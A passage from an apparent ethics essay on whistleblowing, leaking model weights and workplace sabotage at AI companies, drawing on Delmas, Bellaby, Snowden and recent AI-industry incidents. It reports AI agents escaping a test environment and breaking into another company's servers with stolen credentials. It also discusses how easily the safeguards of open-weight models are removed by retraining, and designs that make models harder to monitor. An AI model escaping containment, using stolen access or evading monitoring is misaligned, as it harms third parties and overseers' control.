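2. the leaker has first tried lawful ways of making the information public, unless there is reason to think they would be useless;
3. she takes serious precautions against harm, including editing the material and choosing the recipients carefully.

Delmas offers these three conditions as constraints that normally apply, not as a complete test. One objection to the first is that voters have given the government the job of deciding what the public ought to know. Delmas replies that citizens keep the right to judge secrecy rules, just as they do laws. She adds that past leakers were responding to failures that hardly anyone disputes, and that the risks of a deluded leak are "next to null" if the leaker meets the other two conditions.

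This last claim seems too optimistic. An analyst who first complains through every channel and removes every name can make her leak less harmful, but she could still have misunderstood the programme she is exposing.

### Ellsberg and Snowden

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, gave the *New York Times* most of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American involvement in Vietnam that he had worked on and that ran to about 7,000 pages. It showed that several administrations had misled the public about the war. Ellsberg had first offered it to members of Congress, and he held back the volumes on diplomatic negotiations because he feared disrupting peace efforts. Officials said that publication endangered American troops, but Delmas reports that no evidence supported this.

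Few real leaks meet her conditions as well as Ellsberg's. He knew what was in the documents, chose which ones to release, and had tried a lawful route. Because the documents were a history, they also contained little about current operations.

Edward Snowden is a harder case. In 2013, while working as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications, he took classified files from it. In *The ethics of whistleblowing*, Bellaby (2017) puts the number at 1.7 million. The files showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk and obtaining data from large internet companies. According to a court opinion that Bellaby cites, the agency gathered 250 million internet communications a year.

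A secret court had approved the surveillance, and two federal judges later disagreed about whether the collection of phone records was constitutional. Delmas thinks Snowden had a good case for disclosure whichever judge was right, because the public should have been able to debate such a programme. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the phone programme went further than Congress had authorised, which strengthens the case for that part of the leak. But Snowden also revealed that the NSA had hacked computers in Hong Kong and mainland China, which many people expect a spy agency to do, so that disclosure needs a separate justification.

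Delmas writes that Snowden did not try to go up the chain of command. Snowden says he raised concerns with colleagues and supervisors, which the NSA disputes. Delmas excuses him either way because of what happened to four NSA employees who had complained before him. One of them, Thomas Drake, went to his superiors, two inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress. He later gave unclassified material to a newspaper. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act but dropped those charges just before his trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Snowden could reasonably conclude from this that complaining lawfully was dangerous and probably useless.

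Snowden took the precaution of giving his files to experienced journalists, who edited them, and Delmas finds his manner of leaking "quite exemplary". Her praise is a little generous. He can't have read everything he took, so he left reporters to choose much of what to publish, and they then had to keep the unpublished files safe. This was much better than posting everything online, but not as good as Ellsberg's way. Delmas is more critical of Manning's release of diplomatic cables. She thinks it reasonable to argue that someone should have sorted and edited them, because prosecutors said the cables identified people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence.

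### Bellaby on the insider's authority

Even if a leak does more good than harm, it is a separate question whether an insider has the right to release the information. Bellaby, a political theorist, argues that a state has authority over secrets because it represents and protects its citizens. In his view, the state loses that authority when its own intelligence agency is the source of the harm, and an insider who knows what is happening can then act for the public instead. He doubts that official overseers can always act for the public, because they depend largely on what the agencies choose to bring them, and their work is also secret, so the public can't check it.

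Sagar's worry about insiders who have only part of the information applies here too, and Bellaby recognises that agencies divide up their work. He therefore asks an insider to weigh the harms and benefits of disclosure against those of silence. He accepts only reasons connected with protecting people as grounds for secrecy, which rightly rules out saving officials from embarrassment. But he lets incidental harms count in favour of disclosure, and it isn't clear why they should count on only one side.

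When the balance is unclear, Bellaby prefers the disclosure least likely to do harm. He sets no fixed order of recipients, but says an insider must not go straight to the widest audience just because it is convenient. If she goes public, she and the journalists should remove details that could endanger people. The engineer doesn't know why the figure changed, so the risk of harm is a good reason to choose an evaluator over a newspaper.

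Delmas mainly asks when a leak is permissible. Bellaby argues that an insider sometimes has a duty to disclose, and that this duty is stronger for senior staff and for more serious harms. He adds that the personal consequences of disclosing can leave her with a right to disclose but no duty, and cites two surveys in which 69% of whistleblowers lost their jobs or had to retire.

### From states to companies

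An employee who leaks an AI company's files does not override a collective decision in the way that Snowden did, because citizens neither elected the company's executives nor voted to let them decide what the public may know about a model. The company could answer that the leaker still defies a democratic decision, since legislatures have chosen to protect trade secrets. But trade secret law protects a firm's investment in what it knows, without giving the firm authority to judge which dangers the public should hear about.

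This removes Delmas's main objection to leaking, but it also weakens her main argument for it. Citizens have a claim to know what their government does partly because it acts in their name. A company doesn't, and it can usually keep its plans and unfinished research private without explanation. The public's claim to know about them must rest on something else, most plausibly people's strong interest in hearing about a danger that someone else is imposing on them. That would cover information about a model that failed its hacking test, but not about a product that is merely interesting.

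Bellaby's argument changes even more when the wrongdoer is a company. His insider steps in because the state, which would normally judge the matter, is the wrongdoer. When a company does wrong, the state can usually still judge it. The engineer therefore needs to explain why going to a regulator would be inadequate before she turns to the public, and Snowden had a better explanation than most company employees have. She would have a good one if no regulator had power over the danger, or if none could act within eight days.

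Of the arguments against leaking government secrets, the argument from promises applies best to company secrets. The engineer agreed to confidentiality, while Snowden, as Delmas points out, had sworn an oath to defend the Constitution, not an oath of secrecy. Still, the engineer's promise can't oblige her to conceal a fraud, and some agreements are less voluntary than they look, as Kokotajlo's case suggests.

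Leaking a company's secrets can also cause harm, since a method for breaking into networks is dangerous whoever owned it. Companies have begun to describe this danger the way governments do. OpenAI says it protects its technology "as a matter of national importance", according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). Such claims need checking, because governments have exaggerated them to avoid embarrassment and companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate them too.

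Delmas's point about trust applies only partly here. If a company has hidden a danger, the public is better off trusting it less. But the engineer's colleagues may have done nothing wrong, and a leak can make them wary of speaking openly in front of her. Achiam had the same worry about the open letter.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials. OpenAI let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine its internal records of the attack. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical point of contact, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

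On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, the company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

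OpenAI later called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

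Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the allegations on 8 October in posts on X and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They knew of some of the allegations from what OpenAI had told them, and of others from rumours.

| Allegation | Their answer |
|---|---|
| They told The Information, a news site, about a supposed new design that makes models harder to monitor | They were not the source and don't know who was. The article undermined their own efforts to limit such designs |
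| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | Talking to METR was his job. OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood |
| Balesni spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable, in discussion with board members and top executives. He checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
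| Wang accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes |
| They shared a board-level memo | OpenAI never raised this with them, and they believe it rests on a mistaken assumption |

In Korbak's case, and largely in Balesni's, the dispute is about permission. Whether Korbak leaked depends on whether his role allowed him to send METR what he sent. If it didn't, his good faith would affect only how much anyone should blame him. OpenAI says its policies were "clear". According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent and the three acted within the norms of the time.

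Both accounts could be partly true. A general rule on sensitive information may have been clear, but not how it applied to a new kind of investigation. Managers can also give permission implicitly if they watch staff share material for months without objecting, though a custom of talking freely to METR wouldn't cover every document. An outsider would need to see the policy in force that day, the messages and any approvals to settle the matter. Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

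Wang's case is different because opening an executive's email, even deliberately, would breach confidentiality but would not be a leak unless whoever opened it passed the contents on.

All three say they had authority to disclose the information, and none claims that wrongdoing at OpenAI justified an unauthorised disclosure. Conditions like Delmas's would therefore matter only if the defence of authority failed. Even then, an evaluator the company had brought in would be among the least harmful recipients.

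The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still reported two conflicting accounts of the dismissals. Written rules wouldn't settle what happened, but without them, cautious employees will probably tell evaluators less than the company wants.

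### Leaking and spying

On 9 October the FBI arrested another OpenAI employee, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recording device behind a television in a room where executives held confidential meetings. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private talks. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, and he faces up to five years in prison if convicted. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

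Prosecutors have pointed to Alfozan's links with Saudi Arabia, saying its government booked flights for him and his family to leave the United States on 12 October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. But the complaint does not accuse him of spying. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that nobody should assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

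If the allegation is true, Alfozan covertly obtained confidential information, but that alone would not make him a leaker or a spy. Leaking requires releasing the information, and the charge concerns only the recording. He would be a spy only if he obtained it to give someone an advantage over the people it belongs to.

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is much clearer. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted him of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material about AI to benefit China. Passing files to a foreign state also fits the literal definition of releasing them without permission. But Delmas's leakers want the public to see the secret and argue about it, while a spy's employer usually benefits only if the public never sees it.

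The way someone gets confidential material can be wrong in itself, whatever she does with it later. The engineer opened a log that her job gave her access to. If she had hidden a recorder in a meeting room to find out who changed the figure, she would have wronged everyone who spoke there, even if she never released the recording.

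## Why releasing model weights differs from releasing documents

A recording like the one prosecutors accuse Alfozan of making might embarrass a company or help a rival. Leaked weights would also let other people use the company's model.

### Telling people something and letting them do something

If the engineer publishes the test log, some readers may want a model that helps people break into computer networks, but they would still need access to the model or the skill to break in themselves. If she publishes the weights, anyone able to run them can use the model's skill without understanding how it works.

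A published document does good when enough people read it and press the company to change, and a malicious reader usually gains little from it. Published weights can do serious harm even if only a few people misuse them.

The engineer can also take fewer precautions with weights. Delmas expects a careful leaker to edit her material, and the engineer could easily remove customers' names from a log, but she can't redact a model's hacking ability from its weights. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough retraining. People have already retrained thousands of openly available text models to remove their safeguards. Separate filters that check requests offer even less protection, because anyone running a private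 copy of the model can switch them off.

If the engineer has misread the log, the company can publish an explanation and fair-minded readers will change their minds, but an explanation can't stop a released model from working. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an older version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it chose to publish. Casper and colleagues reported more than 3 million monthly downloads of that model, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people using or sharing the copies.

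A criminal can also use some documents directly, such as a leaked attack program, while the weights of an old, weak model may add nothing to what people can already do. The important difference is how much skill the recipient still has to supply, which is very little with the weights of a leading model but all of it with a memo about a failed test.

### Weights as evidence

People can also learn something from weights. Suppose a company had built a backdoor into its chatbot, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular phrase or other trigger. An outsider who can only send the chatbot questions might never find the trigger. With the weights, she could study the calculations inside the model, retrain it to see what emerged, and test it for months without the company watching or replacing it with a cleaner version.

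Some safety research depends on access to model weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that this research includes some of the institute's own work. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, independent researchers could study a model close to the best then available.

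Weights are poorer evidence than documents of what people did. They could show that the engineer's model fails the hacking test, but not that anyone altered the result or that an executive knew. Outsiders would also need proof, probably from documents, that the leaked file was the model the company meant to sell.

Finding a hidden flaw also takes expertise and a lot of computing power, so a few well-equipped evaluators could probably find most of the evidence in the weights. Releasing the weights to everyone else would add much less evidence but create most of the danger. Other researchers may still notice flaws that the chosen evaluators miss. In a 2023 letter to Meta for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley acknowledged the argument that a larger community can find and fix more weaknesses. But this seems a better argument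 for choosing several evaluators than for giving everyone a copy.

### Can publishing weights be whistleblowing?

Three tests help to decide whether an insider who publishes weights is blowing the whistle, and whether that could justify the leak:

1. Do the weights reveal wrongdoing or a serious danger?
2. Are they the least she could release that would reveal it?
3. Could a regulator or evaluator get access to the model instead?

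Publishing the weights can be whistleblowing only if they reveal something of the kind, and even then the other two tests bear on whether it is justified.

Posting the weights fails the second test because the two versions of the test result would also reveal the arguably serious danger of the engineer's model, along with the apparent falsification. It probably fails the third as well, because an evaluator can test a model without receiving a copy. The senators asked Meta whether it had considered letting researchers use its model through an online service or in a "limited sandbox" that Meta provided. The engineer can't set this up herself, but she can tell a regulator which model to ask for and which test to run.

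Suppose an employee discovers a backdoor in a model that no document mentions. The weights may then be the best evidence of it. But if the model is already on sale, she can tell a regulator what triggers the backdoor, and the regulator can test it on the company's own service.

Some weights might pass all three tests. One example would be a small model that ranks job applications and secretly marks down people from certain neighbourhoods. In this example, the company has destroyed its records, the regulator has refused to investigate, and no evaluator can get access. An employee who gave the weights to the press would let anyone demonstrate the bias, and the model would be of little use to a criminal because it can only rank job applications. The leak would be whistleblowing, and it might well be justified.

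An insider would find it much harder to justify publishing the weights of a leading general-purpose model. They would have to show that no regulator or evaluator could examine the model instead, and even then the evidence might not justify the harm that other people could do with it.

### The best case for release

Some people would defend releasing weights even when a company has done nothing wrong. As applied to an insider, their argument runs roughly as follows:

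1. Outside researchers need weights for some of the work that makes AI safer.
2. If only a few companies hold the best models, those companies have too much power.
3. Those companies can't be trusted to decide who gets access.
4. An insider who is able to release the weights may therefore do so.

The premise about research is true, but it is less clear how much a leak would add. Researchers can already study good models whose developers published the weights, and many universities would probably bar staff from working on a stolen one.

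Defenders of computer networks may have a stronger claim to open weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Another Next Web article argued that defenders may need models without the usual restrictions, because security work involves material that commercial models are trained to refuse. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety organisation, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Either way, Hugging Face didn't need leaked weights, because Z.ai had chosen to publish the model.

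The worry about concentrated power is serious. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that it seems dangerous to think safety requires "an extreme concentration of power", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster owns its models, so no supplier can withdraw them.

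But the Māori project did not require a leak, and a leak spreads power unevenly. Running a leading model takes a lot of computing power, so rival companies and governments would gain more than most citizens. The original company would also keep its staff, computers and whatever model it was training next.

Reports that OpenAI's executives ignored warnings about monitoring are one reason to distrust the companies. Such distrust is a better argument for giving regulators and outside evaluators a say than for an employee releasing the weights. If it is wrong for one company to decide who gets a powerful model, it is hard to see why one of its employees should decide.

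### A developer's release and an employee's

Even if all three premises are true, they mainly support asking or legally requiring developers to publish more of their models. A developer that plans to publish a model can prepare for the release. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including leaving dangerous material out of the training data, testing how easily people can remove the safeguards, and opening access in stages so that the developer can change its plans if something goes wrong. According to *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank CFG, OpenAI delayed a planned open release in 2025 over safety concerns.

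An employee who leaks a model skips all of this. The engineer's company was also relying on its own staff to watch for misuse, so the leaked model may be more dangerous than an equally capable one that its developer had prepared for release.

A release can be unwise even if the developer permits it. CFG points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. But a developer that recklessly publishes a model has at least made the decision openly, about something it built, and people know whom to blame. An employee who leaks the weights makes that decision for the company, her colleagues and everyone the model might be used against. Even the open letter in favour of open-weight models that more than 50 companies signed in July 2026 did not suggest that every model should be open, as the Center for AI Safety notes.

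### LLaMA and Mistral

In late February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The leak exposed no wrongdoing, and it probably came from someone with approved access or someone who knew such a person, not necessarily a Meta employee.

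*Runaway LLaMA* reports that users soon put copies on other sites and that Meta asked for their removal. Meta could get a site to remove a copy, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded. A spokesperson said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended Meta's approach as a balance between responsibility and openness. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the leak had left LLaMA "in the worst place of all", since most of the public still couldn't easily use it but any determined wrongdoer could.

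Three months later, the senators feared that criminals would use LLaMA for fraud and malicious software. They noted that LLaMA would write a letter in which a swindler posed as someone's son and asked for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The existing uses they could cite were milder, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. Stanford University had built a chatbot called Alpaca from LLaMA and taken it offline because it gave false and troubling answers, but nobody could withdraw LLaMA itself.

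The French company Mistral reacted more calmly to a leak in January 2024. On or about 28 January, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model on Hugging Face that came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on one test. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an old model. Mistral had marked the file to make it recognisable. Mensch did not demand its removal, but left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution". The files were still online when VentureBeat reported on the leak. Such a mark can help a company trace a leak, but it can't remove the copies already made.

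There seems to be no publicly known case from 2025 or 2026 of an insider releasing a leading model's weights. Other incidents came closer to leaks of documents. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic accidentally left close to 3,000 unpublished items publicly accessible in March 2026, including what appeared to be a draft announcement of a new model. Readers learned that the model existed but couldn't run it. In April, Fortune described a report that an unauthorised group was using Claude Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies. It still held the weights and could in principle cut the group off. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the dismissals at OpenAI in October concerned information, some of it allegedly about how the company builds its systems.

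### If good open models already exist

A leaker might reply that publishing one more model does little harm when anyone can already download a good one. This argument is less convincing the further the leaked model is ahead of the best open one.

On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, which companies sell without publishing their weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this by finding when a closed model first reached Kimi's score on a general index of ability. The gap is wider for hacking, the ability that worries the engineer. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind on computer security.

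If open models keep up this pace, leaking the best model on sale would give everyone its abilities perhaps three to seven months early. That is less alarming than a permanent change, but a few months can matter a great deal in computer security. AISI calls the gap "preparation time" because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. Open models are already useful to attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's newer open model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 each. This gives the leaker's reply some support, since that danger exists without any leak, but it also shows how much defenders need the time they have.

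A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, only matched models from before those gains. Leaking Mythos Preview that summer would have released a much more capable hacking tool than those already available, even though open models were only four to seven months behind.

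These measurements compare open models only with publicly available closed models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and the engineer's model hasn't launched yet. If it is well ahead of anything on sale, leaking it would do more harm than the published gap suggests. Leaking a model no better than one anyone can download would do little harm, but also little for outside research or the balance of power.

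## Sabotage: destroying or disrupting the work itself

Unlike a leak, which spreads what a company has made, sabotage stops the company from making or using it. Sabotage can also be done without revealing anything. For example, the engineer could break the launch system and let her colleagues think it was an accident.

### The older meaning

"Sabotage" once covered much more than damage. The American economist Thorstein Veblen, in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921), traced the word to *sabot*, the French for a wooden shoe, and to the slow, clumsy movement of someone wearing a pair. French trade unionists used it for passive resistance at work. The Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), a radical American union, called it a "conscientious withdrawal of efficiency". Veblen counted both strikes and lockouts, in which an employer shuts workers out, as sabotage. He also included the business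 practice of keeping factories half idle to hold prices up. Most of this was legal, and he thought people hostile to organised workers had exaggerated the violent part.

The IWW organiser Elizabeth Gurley Flynn (1917), in *Sabotage*, defined the term about as broadly. Scottish dockers who lost a strike in 1889 went back and worked as slowly and clumsily as the strike-breakers had, and by her account they soon won everything they had struck for. French railway staff obeyed every line of their rule book until the trains barely ran. Flynn also included a waiter who told a customer that the lobster salad was made of six weeks' leftovers, which she called "open mouth" sabotage.

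A definition of sabotage that covers a striker, someone who wrecks a loom and a waiter who warns customers of a danger doesn't help much in judging any of them. The striker breaks nothing, and the waiter's warning is close to whistleblowing because the customers can avoid the danger. It is clearer to keep "sabotage" for deliberate damage or disruption from within. Veblen complained that narrowing the word made it "a means of denunciation rather than of understanding". He had a point, and we shouldn't assume that every act the narrow definition covers is wrong.

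Flynn refused to defend sabotage on moral grounds, saying that if workers thought it necessary, that made it moral. But one of her examples contains a moral argument. She imagined kitchen staff throwing half a pound of salt into a filthy cauldron of soup, and said the diners would be better off with soup they couldn't eat than with soup that slowly poisoned them. The engineer could make much the same argument about her company's customers. The union later withdrew Flynn's pamphlet from its official literature.

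### Strikes, refusals and off switches

If the engineer goes on strike, she withholds her own labour, and the company knows what it has lost and why. It can negotiate with her or give the job to someone else. The same is true on a smaller scale if she refuses only this launch.

Working to rule can be more disruptive. She might delay the launch by a week by insisting on every check in the launch procedure, including the ones everybody skips. But the company wrote the procedure and can change it. It would become sabotage if she started inventing faults.

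Deliberately slow work is a borderline case, and whether it counts as sabotage depends mostly on what the engineer tells people. An engineer who announces that she is going slow in protest is withholding effort, as a striker does. If she pretends to be working hard while making sure that the software won't be ready, it seems fair to call that sabotage, because her manager is planning around a lie and the effect is much like that of a planted fault.

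She may also have the authority to stop a release that looks unsafe. If she does, and she halts the launch and says the altered test result is the reason, she is doing her job, even if an executive soon overrules her. But being able to log in and stop a launch does not give her that authority. If she may halt launches only for technical faults and reports a fault that doesn't exist, she has used her permission for something it was never meant to cover and lied to hide that.

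### The argument from defence of others

A passer-by may wreck a stranger's car to stop him driving it into a crowd. Most people accept this, and it is the natural model for defending sabotage that aims to prevent a disaster. Applied to the engineer, the argument needs five premises:

1. The launch threatens grave and wrongful harm to other people.
2. Breaking the launch system has a real chance of preventing that harm.
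3. No milder means would prevent it.
4. The damage is proportionate to the harm it prevents.
5. The people who bear the damage have lost their claim against it.

Unlike the passer-by, who can see the crowd, the engineer is uncertain about the danger. She can be fairly sure that the model failed the test once, but not that the test was sound. She knows even less about how many attacks the model would lead to, which depends partly on what criminals can already do with other tools.

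The engineer knows the launch system well enough to predict that her sabotage will break it. But the second premise, that breaking it will prevent the harm, depends on what other people do next. If they don't know why the launch failed, they will repair the system and launch the same model a few days later, with the false figure still in the file. The delay prevents harm only if somebody uses the time to act. A regulator might, if the engineer had alerted it, but if it learned that she had also sabotaged the system, it would have a new reason to doubt her evidence.

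When judging whether milder means would work, a worker considering sabotage knows whom she has asked and what they said. She doesn't know whether a colleague has already gone to the board, or how quickly a regulator would act with both files in front of it. If she hasn't reported anything yet, she can't claim that reporting would fail. That claim would be much stronger if she had first followed De George's steps as far as the board and then tried an outside authority.

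Sabotaging one launch system sounds less damaging than attacking computer networks. A worker who does it in secret can estimate the damage, but with less confidence than she might think, because systems share parts and she can't ask other teams what else will stop working.

Defenders of sabotage are most likely to pass over the last premise. Philosophers who write about self-defence say that a person responsible for a wrongful threat can become liable to defensive harm, meaning that the harm does not wrong him. Whoever falsified the figure may be liable, and perhaps the company is too, as the owner of the system. A colleague who loses a month's work is not liable if he knew nothing about the test, and customers who rely on the same system for something else certainly aren't.

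The argument can still hold without the fifth premise if the sabotage prevents much more harm than it causes. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker, caught in a blizzard, who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker is right to burn the furniture even though the owner has done nothing to lose his claim to it, but he owes the owner its price. A saboteur could accept this kind of debt too, but only if she is willing to say what she did.

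The engineer's case needs all five premises to be true, which may be unlikely even if each is probable on its own. If the engineer were 80 per cent sure of each, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. They aren't really independent, so the figure is only an illustration. A defender could reply that nobody needs certainty in an emergency, and that a one-in-three chance of preventing a catastrophe is worth a broken launch system. That is a serious reply, but anyone with a sufficiently frightening belief could make it. An employee who thought that safety tests were helping a reckless rival to win could use it to justify sabotaging the tests.

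These arguments do not rule out every case of sabotage. Suppose a company is about to connect a model to a hospital's prescribing system tonight. An engineer has watched it prescribe lethal doses, her manager has admitted this in writing, and the regulator cannot order a halt until tomorrow. She can block the connection without affecting anything patients now depend on, and she tells the regulator that she has done it. It is hard to see what would be wrong with that. But the example depends on many details, and a real employee would have to guess nearly all of them.

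### Environmental saboteurs

Environmentalists have argued about such premises for decades. In *Ecosabotage and Civil Disobedience* (1990), the American philosopher Michael Martin described ecosabotage as, roughly, a secret, illegal act, done from moral or religious concern and meant to stop or slow something the person believes will damage the environment. Civil disobedience is usually defined as breaking the law openly to appeal to the public, so secret sabotage does not qualify. Martin thought good consequences might still justify some ecosabotage, but that Dave Foreman, a founder of the radical group Earth First!, had not fully justified it in any concrete case.

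In *Is Ecosabotage Civil Disobedience?* (2001), Jennifer Welchman argued that the standard definition of civil disobedience is too narrow, because it also excludes people who obstruct what they oppose instead of appealing to the public about it. Under a broader definition, some ecosabotage could count as civil disobedience. That would change how we describe the saboteurs but do little to justify them, since openly obstructing a harmless project would also be civil disobedience and would still be a mistake.

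The Swedish writer Andreas Malm defends sabotage in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). He argues that decades of peaceful protest have not stopped investment in fossil fuels, and that movements people now admire, such as the British suffragettes, destroyed property. He also argues that a radical wing can make moderates' demands look reasonable. Malm wants saboteurs to avoid hurting people. He describes how he and other activists let down the tyres of large cars in rich parts of Stockholm in 2007 and left leaflets on the windscreens explaining why.

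Critics answer that sabotage can turn the public against a cause and give governments an excuse to crack down on it. Historians can't easily tell how much the suffragettes' broken windows helped. Saboteurs who mean to damage only property can also hurt people. In 1987 a saw at a Californian mill struck a metal spike in a log and shattered, badly injuring a worker, George Alexander. Activists had been spiking trees to deter logging, though nobody established who had spiked that one.

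Even someone persuaded by Malm should hesitate to apply his argument to an AI company. Anyone can check the evidence that burning fossil fuels warms the planet, but few people can open the file that contains the engineer's evidence. The engineer has also made promises to the company, whereas an activist who lets down a stranger's tyres has made none to the stranger. And a launch that fails for no apparent reason won't persuade anyone, because a radical wing can influence a public debate only if the public knows what it did and why, which the activists explain in their leaflets.

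Delmas, who defended some government leaks as political vigilantism, considered a wider range of lawbreaking in her 2018 book *A Duty to Resist*. Her subject is uncivil disobedience, meaning principled lawbreaking that is covert, evasive, violent or offensive. She argues that the duties people usually cite as reasons to obey the law, such as fairness and helping those in danger, can require people to break it, sometimes uncivilly. Those who hid people escaping from slavery, for example, had to work in secret because the fugitives would otherwise have been caught and returned. She still expects people who act uncivilly to respect others' basic interests and to choose the least harmful course that would work.

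One objection is that this kind of lawbreaking damages the trust that citizens of a fairly decent society need in one another. Delmas can answer that the injustice had already damaged it, at least for the victims. That answer is strong for people whom a society has shut out of its politics, but weaker for well-paid engineers whose employers badly need them and who can often reach a reporter or legislator. Still, Delmas shows that secrecy alone doesn't make an act wrong, so the case against the engineer's sabotage has to rest on whom she would be deceiving and how the deception would affect them.

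### Deceiving the people who rely on the work

The rescuers deceived slave-catchers, who had no right to know where the fugitives were, but the engineer would be deceiving her own team. When the launch fails, her colleagues will spend days looking for an ordinary mistake. They may blame the person who last worked on the code or change code that was working.

She would also be doing something similar to what alarmed her in the first place, because a hidden fault makes colleagues believe something false about the launch system. She may have a better motive than whoever changed the figure, but her colleagues would be no better able to make sensible decisions than the executives who read the altered summary.

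Flynn answered the complaint that sabotage is underhanded by saying that it takes courage and is really "an open thing", because the boss soon finds out. That was plausible when a cook put half a pound of salt in the soup, because the employer knew at once that the staff were behind it and roughly what they wanted. An employer doesn't learn the same things from a software fault. Researchers who train AI models see unexplained failures all the time, and can spend months on one without suspecting sabotage.

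An engineer who sabotages a system could reduce the harm to her colleagues by leaving a note, unsigned if she wished, saying that the damage was deliberate, where it was and why she had done it. They would still lose the launch, but they would not lose a month searching for the fault, and no innocent person would take the blame. She would still have broken her promise and damaged property, but the note would remove most of the deception. Saboteurs seldom leave one, presumably because it would also help the company repair the system sooner.

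### Saboteurs with a grievance

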